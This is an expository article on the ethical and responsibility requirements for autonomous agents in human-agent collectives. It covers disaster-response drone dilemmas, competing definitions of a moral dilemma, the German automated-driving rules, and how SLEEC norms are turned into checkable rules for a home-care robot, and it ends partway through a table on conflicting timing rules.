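# Ethical and responsibility requirements for autonomous agents facing dilemmas in human-agent collectives

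## Human-agent collectives and why their ethics must be checkable

A human-agent collective is a team of people and autonomous machines in which initiative and control pass between members as the task requires. The machines, called agents, are programs or robots that sense their surroundings and act without waiting for an instruction. An agent sometimes has to act when no person is directing it, and every available action may do some harm or break some duty. Its designers therefore have to decide in advance what it may do, and somebody has to be able to confirm that the finished system follows those decisions. Most of the methods come from machine ethics, which studies how to build moral constraints into machines, and formal verification, which uses mathematics to establish how a system can behave.

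### From tool to team member

In *Human-Agent Collectives*, Jennings and colleagues (2014) gave that name to a class of systems they saw emerging from ordinary computing, in which a person issues instructions and a passive machine carries them out. Even research on software agents mostly kept the agents in the background and assumed a fixed line of authority between person and program. In a collective, a person may be in charge while an agent suggests options, or an agent may be in charge while people support it, as in automatic parking and algorithmic trading. The arrangement can also change partway through a task, when a more urgent request calls the person away or when the agent meets something unexpected and has to ask for help.

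Their example is the aftermath of a natural disaster. First responders send a group of unmanned aircraft to photograph an area, with orders not to disturb anyone until the whole job is complete. The aircraft work alone until one has to manoeuvre in a tight space to get a particular view of a building and requests assistance. As the effort grows to hundreds of responders and volunteers, the coordinators rely more on agents to compute plans, but intervene when they notice that the agents are misjudging what tired people can still do. Jennings and colleagues call this flexible autonomy. They also stress that a collective is open, meaning that its members have different owners and aims, come together for a task and then disband. Nobody can order a local volunteer to search the next district, so the system needs incentives. It also needs a record of where each piece of information came from and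 who acted on it.

The usual approach to ethics in machinery assumes that one operator controls one tool. The operator's judgement covers whatever the tool does, and the operator is the obvious person to answer for it. This approach is harder to apply in a collective, where no single person's judgement covers every action. In *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings (2021) conceded that the 2014 framework had left out the ethics of reducing human autonomy and had not explicitly considered how to manage human or machine failures.

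Some of the moral judgement has to be built into an agent's design, because a person cannot reliably approve every morally weighty act. A drone that has lost radio contact cannot request approval, and approval is a limited safeguard even when contact holds. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of research on drone swarms in disaster response, argues that a human in the loop is not enough. The operator sees data that software has already filtered, scored and ranked, and may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt or dissent.

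### The disaster-response team

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023), in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, describe one such collective in enough detail to analyse. Their scenario builds on earlier work, including Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2016), *A disaster response system based on human-agent collectives*. Two teams share the airspace over a disaster area while searching for casualties or resources. The first has two drones, two bronze commanders, a silver commander and a planning agent, and it covers two target locations. The second has one of each and covers a single location. The ranks come from the emergency services, where bronze commanders make operational decisions and silver commanders make tactical ones. There is also a gold level, which is not used in the scenario.

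| Member | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Bronze commander | Watches the video from a drone, changes its route, and takes manual control to look at a location more closely or drop medical supplies |
| Silver commander | Works at the base station; creates tasks, orders launches and landings, draws routes by hand or has the planning agent compute them, and flags images for a bronze commander to examine |
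| Planning agent | Estimates travel times and assigns drones to targets according to the fuel they have left |
| Drone | Flies to its target, raises an alert at an unsafe altitude, exchanges routes and availability with other drones, and accepts or rejects requests for manual control |

An eleventh component, the environment agent, belongs to neither team. It holds shared facts such as wind strength, rain and ground visibility.

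Authority here is not strictly top-down, since agents can refuse some requests from human commanders. A drone can reject a bronze commander's request for manual control while it is avoiding an intruder or its battery is too low. The planning agent can reject the silver commander's request for a new plan if the plan would use the drone of a bronze commander who is busy flying manually. The two teams' drones also negotiate over their shared airspace on behalf of their commanders.

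### From a norm to a requirement

Everyone in these teams would presumably agree that the drones should avoid harming people, but that principle gives an engineer very little guidance. Any drone in the air poses a small risk to people below, and a drone that stays on the ground may leave a casualty undiscovered. Even a rule as blunt as "don't kill" is not specified in terms of machine movements, as Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) observe in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, so a machine would first have to work out which movements would amount to killing in a given setting.

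Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, find the same gap in the high-level principles of international bodies. These bodies ask that an agent respect privacy or well-being but give little guidance on how to apply or enforce such principles. The paper closes the gap with short rules that have a trigger, a response and often a time limit. One rule requires a care robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm.

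Abeywickrama and Ramchurn have a comparable rule for the drones. If the wind is adverse, the rain is heavy or ground visibility is low before a flight, the drones must be on the ground at the next step. Three hypothetical mornings show how this rule differs from the norm it serves.

| Before the flight | What happens next | The weather rule | "Avoid harming people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair weather | The drones launch; one fails and injures a bystander | Kept | Broken, unless accidents do not count |
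| Heavy rain | The drones stay down; a casualty dies undiscovered | Kept | Depends on whether omissions count |
| Heavy rain | The drones launch and return without incident | Broken | Kept, unless taking the risk was itself wrong |

Two people who read the same log must agree on whether the rule in the third column was breached, because the rule mentions only facts in the log, it states when it applies and when the response is due, and one bad step is enough to show a breach. They could argue endlessly about the last column.

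The first row also shows a drawback of precision. The weather rule stands in for the norm but blocks only one route to harm, so a real team would need many such rules and some argument that together they cover enough. "Heavy" and "adverse" also remain vague until someone attaches figures to them. Longo warns that when organisations turn principles into audit trails and checklists, the result may demonstrate control on paper without supporting anyone's judgement. A check can establish that a system follows the rules its designers wrote, but people still have to debate whether those rules are good.

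### Four kinds of requirement

Keeping drones grounded in a storm is a safety requirement, which Abeywickrama and Ramchurn define as nothing bad happening. Their other safety rules forbid a drone to stay above 500 feet or enter a no-fly zone. To check such rules, an engineer only needs to know which states the system enters.

Requirements on ethical choice apply when no harmless option remains, as when a drone has been out of contact for so long that even waiting is dangerous. A list of prohibitions gives no guidance when every available action breaks one of them. The engineer needs to know the alternatives and have some principle for comparing them.

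Control concerns who may hold authority at a given moment. For example, a bronze commander gets manual control of the drone only when it is neither in an emergency nor short of battery. Checking this rule means looking at the states of the commander and the drone at the same time.

Responsibility requirements concern tracing an outcome back to the people and agents who brought it about. Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2021), in *Different Forms of Responsibility in Multiagent Systems*, call for formal tools that identify who is responsible for an outcome and who is to blame or must account for it. Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings describe a case that shows why such tools are needed. Drones photograph a disaster area, people and image-recognition software label the pictures together, other people pick out places that need food, and planning agents help allocate deliveries to a second set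 of drones. If a parcel goes missing, any human or machine along the chain may be at fault, and finding the fault may be impossible unless the system has tracked the data and decisions throughout.

Records may not be enough either. In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) apply the term human-agent collective to systems that include language models. They prove, within a mathematical model of such teams, that no scheme for assigning responsibility to individuals can meet all four of their conditions for legitimacy once the agents' autonomy passes a certain threshold and people and machines influence one another in a loop. It is unclear how closely real teams resemble the model, but the theorem is a reason to consider responsibility while the team is being designed.

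Writers disagree most about how to distinguish safety from ethics. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn adopt the computer scientist Francesca Rossi's point that an action that causes harm can count as unsafe but may not be unethical if the harm was accidental. For example, a sudden gust might throw a well-maintained drone against a pedestrian. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) likewise treats safety as mainly the avoidance of unintended harm.

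An agent's conduct can also be unsafe but arguably ethical. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot on a narrow bridge with one person in its way and another drowning in the river below. If the robot has learned to rank rescue above the duty not to push anyone, and pushes the first person to save the second, Dargasz considers its conduct arguably justifiable. The same conduct would grossly violate any ordinary safety standard. One can reject the robot's ranking and still accept that no safety rule could have settled which duty should come first.

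*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) holds that safety cannot be cleanly separated from ethics, because avoiding harm is itself an ethical concern, though not the only one. This seems right, and it is compatible with Rossi's point, which is about the verdict on a particular act. It also guards against a misuse of that point. If the designers could have foreseen the gust but left out the weather rule, the harm was still unintended, but they bear some responsibility for it. Keeping the four kinds apart is useful in practice because each calls for different evidence, so a design that passes on one may never have been checked on the others.

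### Models, model checking and theories of ethics

A formal model is a description of a system exact enough for a computer to work through. It consists of the states the system can be in and the rules for moving between them. For example, a simple model of a drone and the weather has four states, because the drone is either on the ground or in the air and the weather is either fair or risky. Its rules are that a drone on the ground may launch or stay, a drone in the air may fly on or land, and the weather may change at any step. The model leaves out everything else about the drone, and the modeller must judge whether any of it matters. A model can represent people in the same way. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn represent a bronze commander by states such as monitoring a video feed or requesting manual control.

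Model checking automatically searches every state that a finite model can reach to decide whether a requirement always holds. Suppose an engineer gives a model checker the four-state model and the weather rule, written as a logical formula. The checker finds that the model allows a launch when the drone is on the ground and the weather is risky. The rule fails, and the checker returns the sequence of steps that breaks it, called a counterexample. The engineer changes the model so that the drone can launch only from the state with fair weather, and runs the search again. Every step from the risky state now leaves the drone on the ground, so the rule holds. A thousand simulated flights might have missed the one bad sequence, whereas the search covers every sequence the model allows. A person could check four states by hand, but thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations.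 The proof applies only to the model, so it does not cover what happens if the real wind gauge sticks.

The engineer also needs a standard for checking ethical choices, and moral philosophy offers three families of theory. Consequentialists, such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, judge an action by its results and favour the one with the best total on a stated measure of value. Duty-based or deontological ethics, most closely associated with Immanuel Kant, uses rules to classify actions as forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Virtue ethics goes back to Aristotle and locates good conduct in acquired dispositions, such as courage or fairness, that no list of rules fully captures. If a drone's battery were failing, a consequentialist would rank the landing sites by expected damage. A deontologist would first rule out any landing that breaks a prohibition, and a virtue theorist might ask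 what a conscientious pilot would do.

These approaches can give opposite answers. A simple rule against killing forbids pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, but a simple count of lives recommends it. Greene and colleagues report that most people feel this conflict and lean towards the rule. They also find that each approach is hard to build into machines. Rules are easy to implement but rigid, calculations of consequences are complex and may be faulty, and virtue is opaque and takes extensive training towards a goal that nobody can specify. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn chose a consequentialist approach, partly because it weighs the outcomes of each option and partly because their model checker supports it better. A drone that passes their checks has met a consequentialist standard, but a Kantian might still object to what it does.

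An engineer designing such a team first decides which situations count as dilemmas, writes the norms as rules, and describes each dilemma as a formal model. They use these to work out which actions, and then which whole plans, a given principle permits. Next, they divide authority between people and agents and determine who answers for an outcome. They then check the design and test the running system with the people who will depend on it. They can judge how much these methods have established only after completing this work.

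## Deciding which situations count as dilemmas

A drone that must come down on either a parked car or a crowd will do harm either way, but hardly anyone would hesitate to choose the car. Philosophers define a dilemma narrowly enough to exclude this case, while most engineering definitions include it. An engineer listing dilemmas therefore has to choose a definition first, and that choice affects how much of the agent's behaviour people will examine.

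### The strict definition

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines a dilemma, in the strict sense, as a situation in which a person has two duties and can fulfill either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since lost his mind. He should not return it, because protecting people matters more than returning property on time, so the case is not a strict dilemma. Jean-Paul Sartre's student is a better candidate. He wanted to fight the Germans after they killed his brother in 1940, but he was also his mother's one consolation.

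Such conflicts remain even when the duties are ranked in advance. Preventing harm usually matters more than keeping a promise, but the harm may be slight and the promise important. A ranking also cannot resolve a conflict in which a single duty requires two incompatible actions. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will have both killed if she refuses.

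Strict dilemmas look incoherent, but deriving a contradiction from them requires two more principles. The first is that "ought" implies "can", so nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. The second, called agglomeration, is that anyone who ought to do A and ought to do B ought to do both. In the derivation below, O stands for "ought to" and C for "can". The example is a drone with a dying battery that can avoid a stadium crowd or a passing aircraft, but not both.

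| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(A) | The drone ought to keep clear of the crowd |
| 2 | O(B) | The drone ought to keep clear of the aircraft |
| 3 | not C(A and B) | It cannot keep clear of both |
| 4 | O(A and B) | From lines 1 and 2, by agglomeration |
| 5 | C(A and B) | From line 4, because "ought" implies "can" |
| 6 | Contradiction | Lines 3 and 5 cannot both be true |

Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen gave up agglomeration, holding that each duty applies separately but there is no further duty to do both. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg kept agglomeration and treated dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought" implies "can". Philosophers who reject that principle often add that "ought" merely presupposes "can", or suggests it in conversation. King, in *‘Ought Implies Can’*, argues that both fallback positions fail, so anyone who drops the principle needs another explanation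 of why it sounds right.

Another derivation doesn't rely on agglomeration or "ought" implies "can". The drone ought to avoid the aircraft, but can do so only by coming down on the crowd. If a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it brings about, the drone ought to come down on the crowd. It also ought not to, so the same act is both obligatory and forbidden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the assumptions behind this argument are harder to deny than those two principles. Defenders of dilemmas commonly deny that duties extend in this way.

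Ruth Marcus defended the possibility of dilemmas using a definition of consistent rules. She counted a set of rules as consistent if, in some possible world, people can obey all of them in all circumstances. Rules against hitting crowds and against hitting aircraft meet this definition, since we can imagine a world in which no drone ever has to choose between the two. An engineer could therefore write a rulebook that is consistent in Marcus's sense but still leaves an agent with no permitted action in some situations.

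Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman deny that strict dilemmas exist. Zimmerman would say that Sophie has one duty, to save one child or the other. Most people already think this way about a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning swimmers. Defenders reply that guilt is appropriate only for someone who ought to have acted otherwise, and that in hard cases it is appropriate whatever the person does (summarised in Nair, 2015, *Moral dilemmas*). McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, was among those who objected that this assumes the conclusion, because the right emotion may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. An army medic who amputates a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. The objection seems sound, so the argument from guilt does not establish that dilemmas exist.

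*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* describes another argument, by Thomas Nagel. He held that value has several sources that people cannot always compare, so some conflicts may have no resolution. A designer who scores every outcome on one numerical scale has in effect rejected this view, perhaps without noticing.

Engineers do not need to settle most of this dispute. Both sides accept that people sometimes cannot tell which duty prevails, and a machine can follow the instruction "save one or the other" as well as Sophie can. A more practical problem is that the strict definition excludes every case in which one duty overrides another. Engineers still have to handle those cases, because somebody must program the drone to put the crowd before the parked car, even though a person may see that priority at once.

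### Definitions for machines

Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, define an ethical dilemma as a choice in which no option is unambiguously morally preferable. They distinguish the puzzles that philosophers use to test theories from two kinds that concern machines. A common-sense dilemma has an answer that is immediately obvious to a person but not to a machine, such as whether to bake the user a cake or kill the user. These options are morally equivalent for a system that nobody has taught the difference. A machine ethics dilemma arises only because the decision-maker is artificial. For example, a lorry that takes control from its driver whenever people are in its path can prevent a terrorist attack, but robbers can also stop it by standing in the road.

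Bjørgen and colleagues recommend the two machine kinds as benchmarks and built a prototype public repository to collect them. They describe each option by eight features: harm to the user, other people, animals and property; allowing outside forces to do harm; and violations of autonomy, truthfulness and privacy. In one example, a child falls in the path of a self-driving car approaching a narrow tunnel. Driving on harms the child, while swerving into the wall harms the passenger and property. Both options violate the passenger's autonomy because the car makes the choice. The features identify what is at stake but don't measure how much each one counts.

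*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) defines a dilemma as a situation with no satisfying decision, where every choice overrides some moral principle. Their earlier paper, *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*, uses much the same definition and notes that it is the usual one, not the logical one. The earlier paper counts doing nothing as a decision and assumes that the agent knows every possible decision and all its effects, which a drone in trouble rarely does. Which situations count as dilemmas also depends on how many principles the designers adopt, since each new principle can turn an ordinary choice into a dilemma.

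Naumov and Yew (2021), in *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games*, offer the most exact version. An agent faces a dilemma between several statements if it is forced to choose knowingly which of them will become true. The formal definition has two conditions:

- Every action open to the agent guarantees at least one of the statements, whatever the other players do.
- No smaller selection from the statements would meet the first condition, which keeps irrelevant alternatives off the list.

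An agent faces a dilemma if it has only two actions, one that kills Alice and one that kills Bob. The dilemma disappears if the agent gains a third action that kills one of them at random, because it can then leave the outcome to chance. It also disappears if the agent does not know which action kills whom. The same definition applies to a group that chooses its actions jointly.

Naumov and Yew add a limit on acceptable sacrifice. Each action has a cost, and their definition considers only actions whose cost is within the agent's limit. If four actions are guaranteed to kill 5, 9, 5 and 7 people, the cost of each is the number of deaths above the unavoidable five, so the costs are 0, 4, 0 and 2. A limit of zero leaves the two actions that kill five. A limit can therefore leave the agent with fewer outcomes to choose between, or with a single outcome it cannot avoid.

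This definition has two disadvantages for deciding which situations to list. First, it doesn't require the statements to be bad, so a forced choice between serving tea and serving coffee would qualify, and the moral content comes entirely from whoever picks the statements. Second, it depends on what the agent knows, so a drone with a broken camera would face fewer dilemmas than one that can detect the people below, even though its designers know what it might hit. The definition is still useful because applying it requires an engineer to write down what each action guarantees and what it only risks.

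### Four cases from the drone team

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn's *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* takes its definition from Bjørgen and colleagues and applies it to four emergencies.

**Lost communication.** A drone has been out of contact with its server for a long time. Neither the commanders nor the other drones know where it is, so it endangers others for as long as it flies. It can keep waiting for contact, or crash into an empty field if there is one. Its other options are to hit vehicles or structures on the ground, something in the air, animals, or people.

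The drone is flying over a stadium during a match, and its failing battery has a few seconds of power left. It can crash into the stadium and injure players and spectators, or climb above 500 feet and collide with a small civilian aircraft carrying passengers.

**Emergency landing.** The drone's battery is too low to reach the destination or the base, but it can still make a controlled landing if it acts in time. No empty field is in sight, so it may have to land among people, among animals, or on infrastructure such as a public road with power lines.

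An intruder is on a collision course with the drone, and evasive action has failed. The intruder may be a hostile drone, or a bird or drone that has crossed the route by accident. The drone can hit the intruder head on, hit a structure, or climb above 500 feet, where it may meet other aircraft.

The definitions give different verdicts on these cases.

| Case | Strict definition | Bjørgen and colleagues | Bonnemains and colleagues | Naumov and Yew |
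|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost communication, with a field in reach | No: people's safety overrides the value of the drone | Yes, as a common-sense dilemma | Only if wrecking the drone breaks a principle | Not between particular injuries, since waiting guarantees none of them |
| Stadium | Arguably | Yes | Yes | Yes, between "the crowd is hit" and "the aircraft is hit" |
| Emergency landing | No for people against property; arguable for animals against power lines | Yes, partly as a common-sense dilemma | Yes: each site breaks a principle | Yes, if each landing is certain to do its damage |
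| Intruder | Usually not: avoiding a crash overrides the altitude limit | Yes, if it is unclear which option is least bad | Yes, if the altitude limit counts as a principle | Yes, if "the limit is broken" is one of the statements |

The stadium case comes closest to a strict dilemma because the duty not to injure people counts against both options, as Sophie's duty to her children does. But Abeywickrama and Ramchurn point out that the aircraft might survive the impact. Someone who knew the odds might then find one option clearly better, and this would be what philosophers call an epistemic conflict, in which one duty prevails but the agent cannot tell which. The same uncertainty affects the verdict under Naumov and Yew's definition, because climbing guarantees that the drone hits the aircraft but not that anyone on board is hurt.

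Abeywickrama and Ramchurn also say that these situations are dilemmas because every option does some harm, which is a different test from the one they adopt. When a field is in reach, every option does some harm, but one is clearly preferable. Their list still seems right, since a machine needs instructions for that case too. The broad sense of "dilemma" is the most useful one for an engineer, provided that the list records which entries have an obvious answer.

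### Rarity and avoidance

A sceptic could object that hardly any drone will ever fly over a match with seconds of power left and an aircraft overhead, because a competent team would plan routes away from crowds and keep some battery in reserve. On this view, dilemmas are too rare and artificial to write requirements for, and good design would prevent them. Rule 5 of the German Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) gives this approach official support. It requires designers to prevent critical situations, including dilemmas, from arising, and suggests measures such as restricting vehicles to traffic environments they can handle, improving sensors and brakes, and warning people at risk.

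Some research supports the charge that trolley problems are artificial. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that dilemmas about sacrificing one person for several reveal little or nothing about utilitarian judgement. Dahl and Oftedal (2018), in *Trolly dilemmas fail to predict ethical judgment in a hypothetical vaccination context*, gave such dilemmas to 68 members and staff of ethics committees. Their answers did not predict how they judged vaccine trials, even though the trials also raised the question of sacrificing some people to benefit many. These findings are a good reason not to infer people's values from trolley answers, but they are irrelevant to how often a drone will have only harmful options.

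The sceptic is right that prevention should come first. The stadium case should first lead to a requirement on battery reserves and routes. But prevention has limits, and the Ethics Commission concedes that current technology cannot prevent every accident. A disaster-response drone has less room than most machines to avoid risky situations, since its job is to fly where people may be lying injured.

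Philosophers have discussed a similar question about dilemmas that people bring on themselves, for instance by making two promises they know to conflict. Alan Donagan held that such cases reveal no deep flaw in a moral theory, because the person had already disobeyed it. Thomas Hill replied that morality must still guide people in whatever situation they are now in. Hill's position is more useful for engineers, because where a drone lands still matters even if it should never have taken off.

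The objection also doesn't account for conflicts that arise without an accident. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) describes a medical monitoring system that detects risky behaviour in a patient who has told it not to invade his privacy. The system ought to warn the physician and ought to respect the patient's wishes, but it cannot do both. This conflict has exactly the same form as the first three lines of the derivation above. Bonnemains and colleagues give the related example of a home-care robot that must balance its user's privacy against nursing needs. A search drone may face the same conflict whenever its camera passes over a damaged house with people inside.

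Autonomy and care conflict in the same way. The Ethics Commission considers whether a robot that lays out a patient's medicines may force the patient to take them, and concludes that the patient must keep the right to decide. On that view, autonomy overrides care and no strict dilemma remains, but the robot's designers still had to consider the question.

Belloni and colleagues list several ways to manage a conflict, such as delaying the decision, handing it to someone else, giving up a goal or looking for new information. The monitoring system may have time for all of these in an everyday conflict, but a drone about to fall does not have time for any of them. The everyday cases are therefore a strong reason to include dilemmas in a specification, but they do not justify spending months on the stadium case.

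### What German rules standardise

The German government had to decide how far anyone should settle choices in dilemmas in advance. Its transport minister appointed the Ethics Commission, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, which issued twenty rules for automated vehicles. The rules do not apply to drones, but they separate the choices that designers can standardise from those they cannot.

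Under Rule 7, when harm is unavoidable, a vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. The Ethics Commission had doubts even about this priority, because property damage such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid could go on to hurt people. The road with power lines in the emergency landing raises the same difficulty. The Commission still adopted the rule because it was technically feasible and offered the greatest potential for reducing accidents in most cases.

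Rule 8 covers what the Commission calls genuine dilemmatic decisions, such as choosing between one human life and another. These decisions depend on the actual situation, so nobody can clearly standardise them or program them so that they are beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. Courts reach that judgement afterwards, considering the special circumstances, and a programmer cannot easily turn it into a general rule beforehand.

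Under rule 9, a vehicle may not distinguish between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and it may not offset victims against one another. But general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the same rule. The Ethics Commission reconciles the two by comparing such programming to vaccination. Before anyone knows who will be hurt, the programming is in everyone's interest as long as it lowers each person's risk equally. The comparison does not justify sacrificing one person to save several others in an emergency. The commission's members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many can be saved.

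In the stadium case, these rules would probably count against flying the drone up into the aircraft, since that would sacrifice passengers the drone had not yet endangered. But they would hardly justify crashing into the spectators, who are equally uninvolved.

Germany's Autonomous Driving Act, in force since July 2021, takes a similar approach. It requires a collision-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and does not weigh lives by personal characteristics. It does not settle whether a car should save the greater number of people. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* therefore refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas and argues that the law should regulate them. That argument has force because a vehicle with no rule for such a case will still do something, and that may be a default nobody debated, such as braking in its lane.

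### A procedure for the list

The definitions and the German rules suggest a short procedure for each candidate situation.

1. List every option the agent has, including doing nothing, waiting and passing the decision to a person.
2. For each option, write down what it guarantees, what it only risks and which duties it breaks. The eight features of Bjørgen and colleagues are a reasonable checklist.
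3. If some option breaks no duty, leave the situation off the list and write an ordinary requirement to take that option.
4. If every option breaks a duty but an accepted priority decides between them, such as life over property, list the situation as a common-sense dilemma. Record the priority and use the case as a test.
5. If no accepted priority decides, list it as an open dilemma. Note whether people disagree about facts, which better sensors might supply, or about values, which call for an ethical principle and a named person who answers for choosing it.
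6. In either case, add a requirement that makes the situation less likely. Remove the entry only if the design makes the situation impossible.

The list will miss any situation that nobody thought of. The Ethics Commission recommends that a neutral body keep a central catalogue of scenarios, which would at least let teams learn from each other's accidents. Listing a situation also doesn't ensure that the agent will recognise it when it occurs. Bonnemains and colleagues note that a machine has to identify a dilemma before it can deal with one, but they leave the problem of identification unsolved.

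The procedure also examines one agent at a time, so it can miss a conflict that a team faces but none of its members faces alone. Suppose two drones have orders to deliver medicine to different casualties, and there is only one safe place to land. Either drone can do its duty, but not both. Some philosophers doubt that this is a dilemma, because nobody is in a position to choose for both drones. In a human-agent collective, somebody may well be in that position, but disputes over manual control, crash sites and concealed information show that it is not always clear who.

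The list will also omit small risks that add up over many flights. A route over a busy road may be the sensible choice every time, so no single flight looks like a dilemma, even if a year of such flights makes an injury likely.

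## Writing norms as checkable rules

Once a team has listed the dilemmas an agent may face, it must turn norms such as respect for the user's autonomy into rules that a checker can test. Calinescu and colleagues describe a process for doing this. They call the results SLEEC rules because the norms may be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Their example is the ALMI project's home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps its user cook a simple pasta dish and calls emergency support after a fall or a fire.

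### From a principle to a rule

The process has five stages, and a problem at any of them can send the team back to an earlier one.

1. List what the agent can perceive and do.
2. Work with ethicists, lawyers, regulators and users to write rules that apply the relevant principles to those capabilities.
3. Check the rules for faults and repair them.
4. Build the rules into the agent, through its training data and through guardrails that constrain it in operation.
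5. Verify that a model of the agent's design obeys the rules.

If the team cannot complete a stage, it cancels the agent. Calinescu and colleagues consider this a good result because it keeps a machine that could violate people's norms out of use and may expose gaps in regulation.

The team starts with the robot's capabilities because they determine which norms matter. A camera that can recognise a fall can also film visitors, which raises questions of privacy. A norm may also require a new capability. A robot that can tell when its user is unwell has a duty of care, so it needs a way to call for help. The team sorts capabilities into events, which happen at an instant, and measures, which the robot can look up when needed. A smoke alarm going off is an event, and whether the user is busy is a measure.

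No sensor detects autonomy, so the team looks for an observable proxy that captures part of what the principle protects. For a robot deciding whether to call for help, the proxy is the user's assent.

| Step | Result for the home-care robot |
|---|---|
| Principle | Human autonomy |
| Proxy | The user assents to a call for help |
| Capability | Voice recognition, which supplies a yes-or-no measure of assent |
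| Rule | After a fall, call emergency support within 4 minutes; if the user does not assent, make no call for 4 minutes |

Each step loses part of what the norm means. A user with a cognitive impairment may refuse help without understanding how badly hurt they are, and the measure would still record a refusal. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) sets out the elicitation method that stage 2 can use. Townsend and colleagues accept this limit. They say privacy rules make some features of privacy practical to protect but need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves. A single norm can also lead to very different rules. In adult care, dignity may require a robot to use a person's preferred title and to let people make their own tea.

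Townsend and colleagues take their starting principles from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who listed seven basic duties: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice. They add principles from law, professional codes and cultural sources. Ross did not rank his duties, so the people writing the rules have to resolve conflicts between them case by case, mostly by adding exceptions.

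### How exceptions override a default

The SLEEC language uses a few English keywords. The rule about falls contains most of them.

| Keyword | What it introduces | In the fall rule |
|---|---|---|
| when | The event that triggers the rule, with an optional condition | The robot detects a person on the floor |
| then | The response | Call emergency support |
| within | The time limit | 4 minutes |
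| unless | An exception, with an optional response of its own | The user does not assent, in which case make no call for 4 minutes |

Another keyword, "otherwise", specifies a fallback for a missed deadline. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm within two seconds of starting to film near a person, and must return to base if its loudspeaker fails. Every prohibition needs a time limit, because without one a single trigger would disable the prohibited action permanently.

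Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, point out that "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" seems to imply that she will miss it if she is in Rome. But the speaker could add, without contradiction, that she may attend remotely, because the sentence only settles what happens when she is not in Rome. Similarly, a rule that a robot must open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed does not forbid the robot to open them when the user is undressed. A rule writer who wants to forbid this has to say so explicitly, as in the fall rule.

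A rule with several exceptions needs a way to settle which one prevails. In another of Getir Yaman and colleagues' examples, the drone must sound an alarm whenever its camera starts. If a person is nearby, it must return to base instead, because a loud alarm close to someone is antisocial. If the air temperature is above 35°C, the rule requires nothing, because heat suggests a fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy. In the SLEEC language, the last exception whose condition is true overrides everything before it. Troquard and colleagues instead treat each exception as an exception to the one before, so a later one applies only if the conditions of all the earlier ones are also true.

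| Person nearby | Above 35°C | Last true exception prevails | Nested exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | No | Return to base | Return to base |
| No | Yes | Nothing required | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | Yes | Nothing required | Nothing required |

The two readings give different results when it is hot and nobody is near. Troquard and colleagues analyse an example in which a robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. The difference does not show in this example, because under both readings the robot opens the curtains for a user who is dressed and highly distressed. The same words can produce different behaviour in different tools, so a team that moves its rules from one tool to another should test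 every combination of exceptions.

### The fall and the fire

The home-care robot also has a fire rule: it must call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. Each rule is reasonable alone, but they can conflict. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and does not assent to a call, and the smoke alarm then goes off. The rule for falls, as Calinescu and colleagues list it, bars calls for 4 minutes, but they give the figure as 3 when they discuss the conflict. The timeline below uses 4.

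| Alarm after the fall | Call due by | Bar ends | Time in which the robot can obey both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | Minute 2 | Minute 4 | None |
| 1 minute | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | None |
| 2 minutes | Minute 4 | Minute 4 | At most an instant |
| 3 minutes | Minute 5 | Minute 4 | 1 minute |
| 4 minutes | Minute 6 | Minute 4 | 2 minutes |

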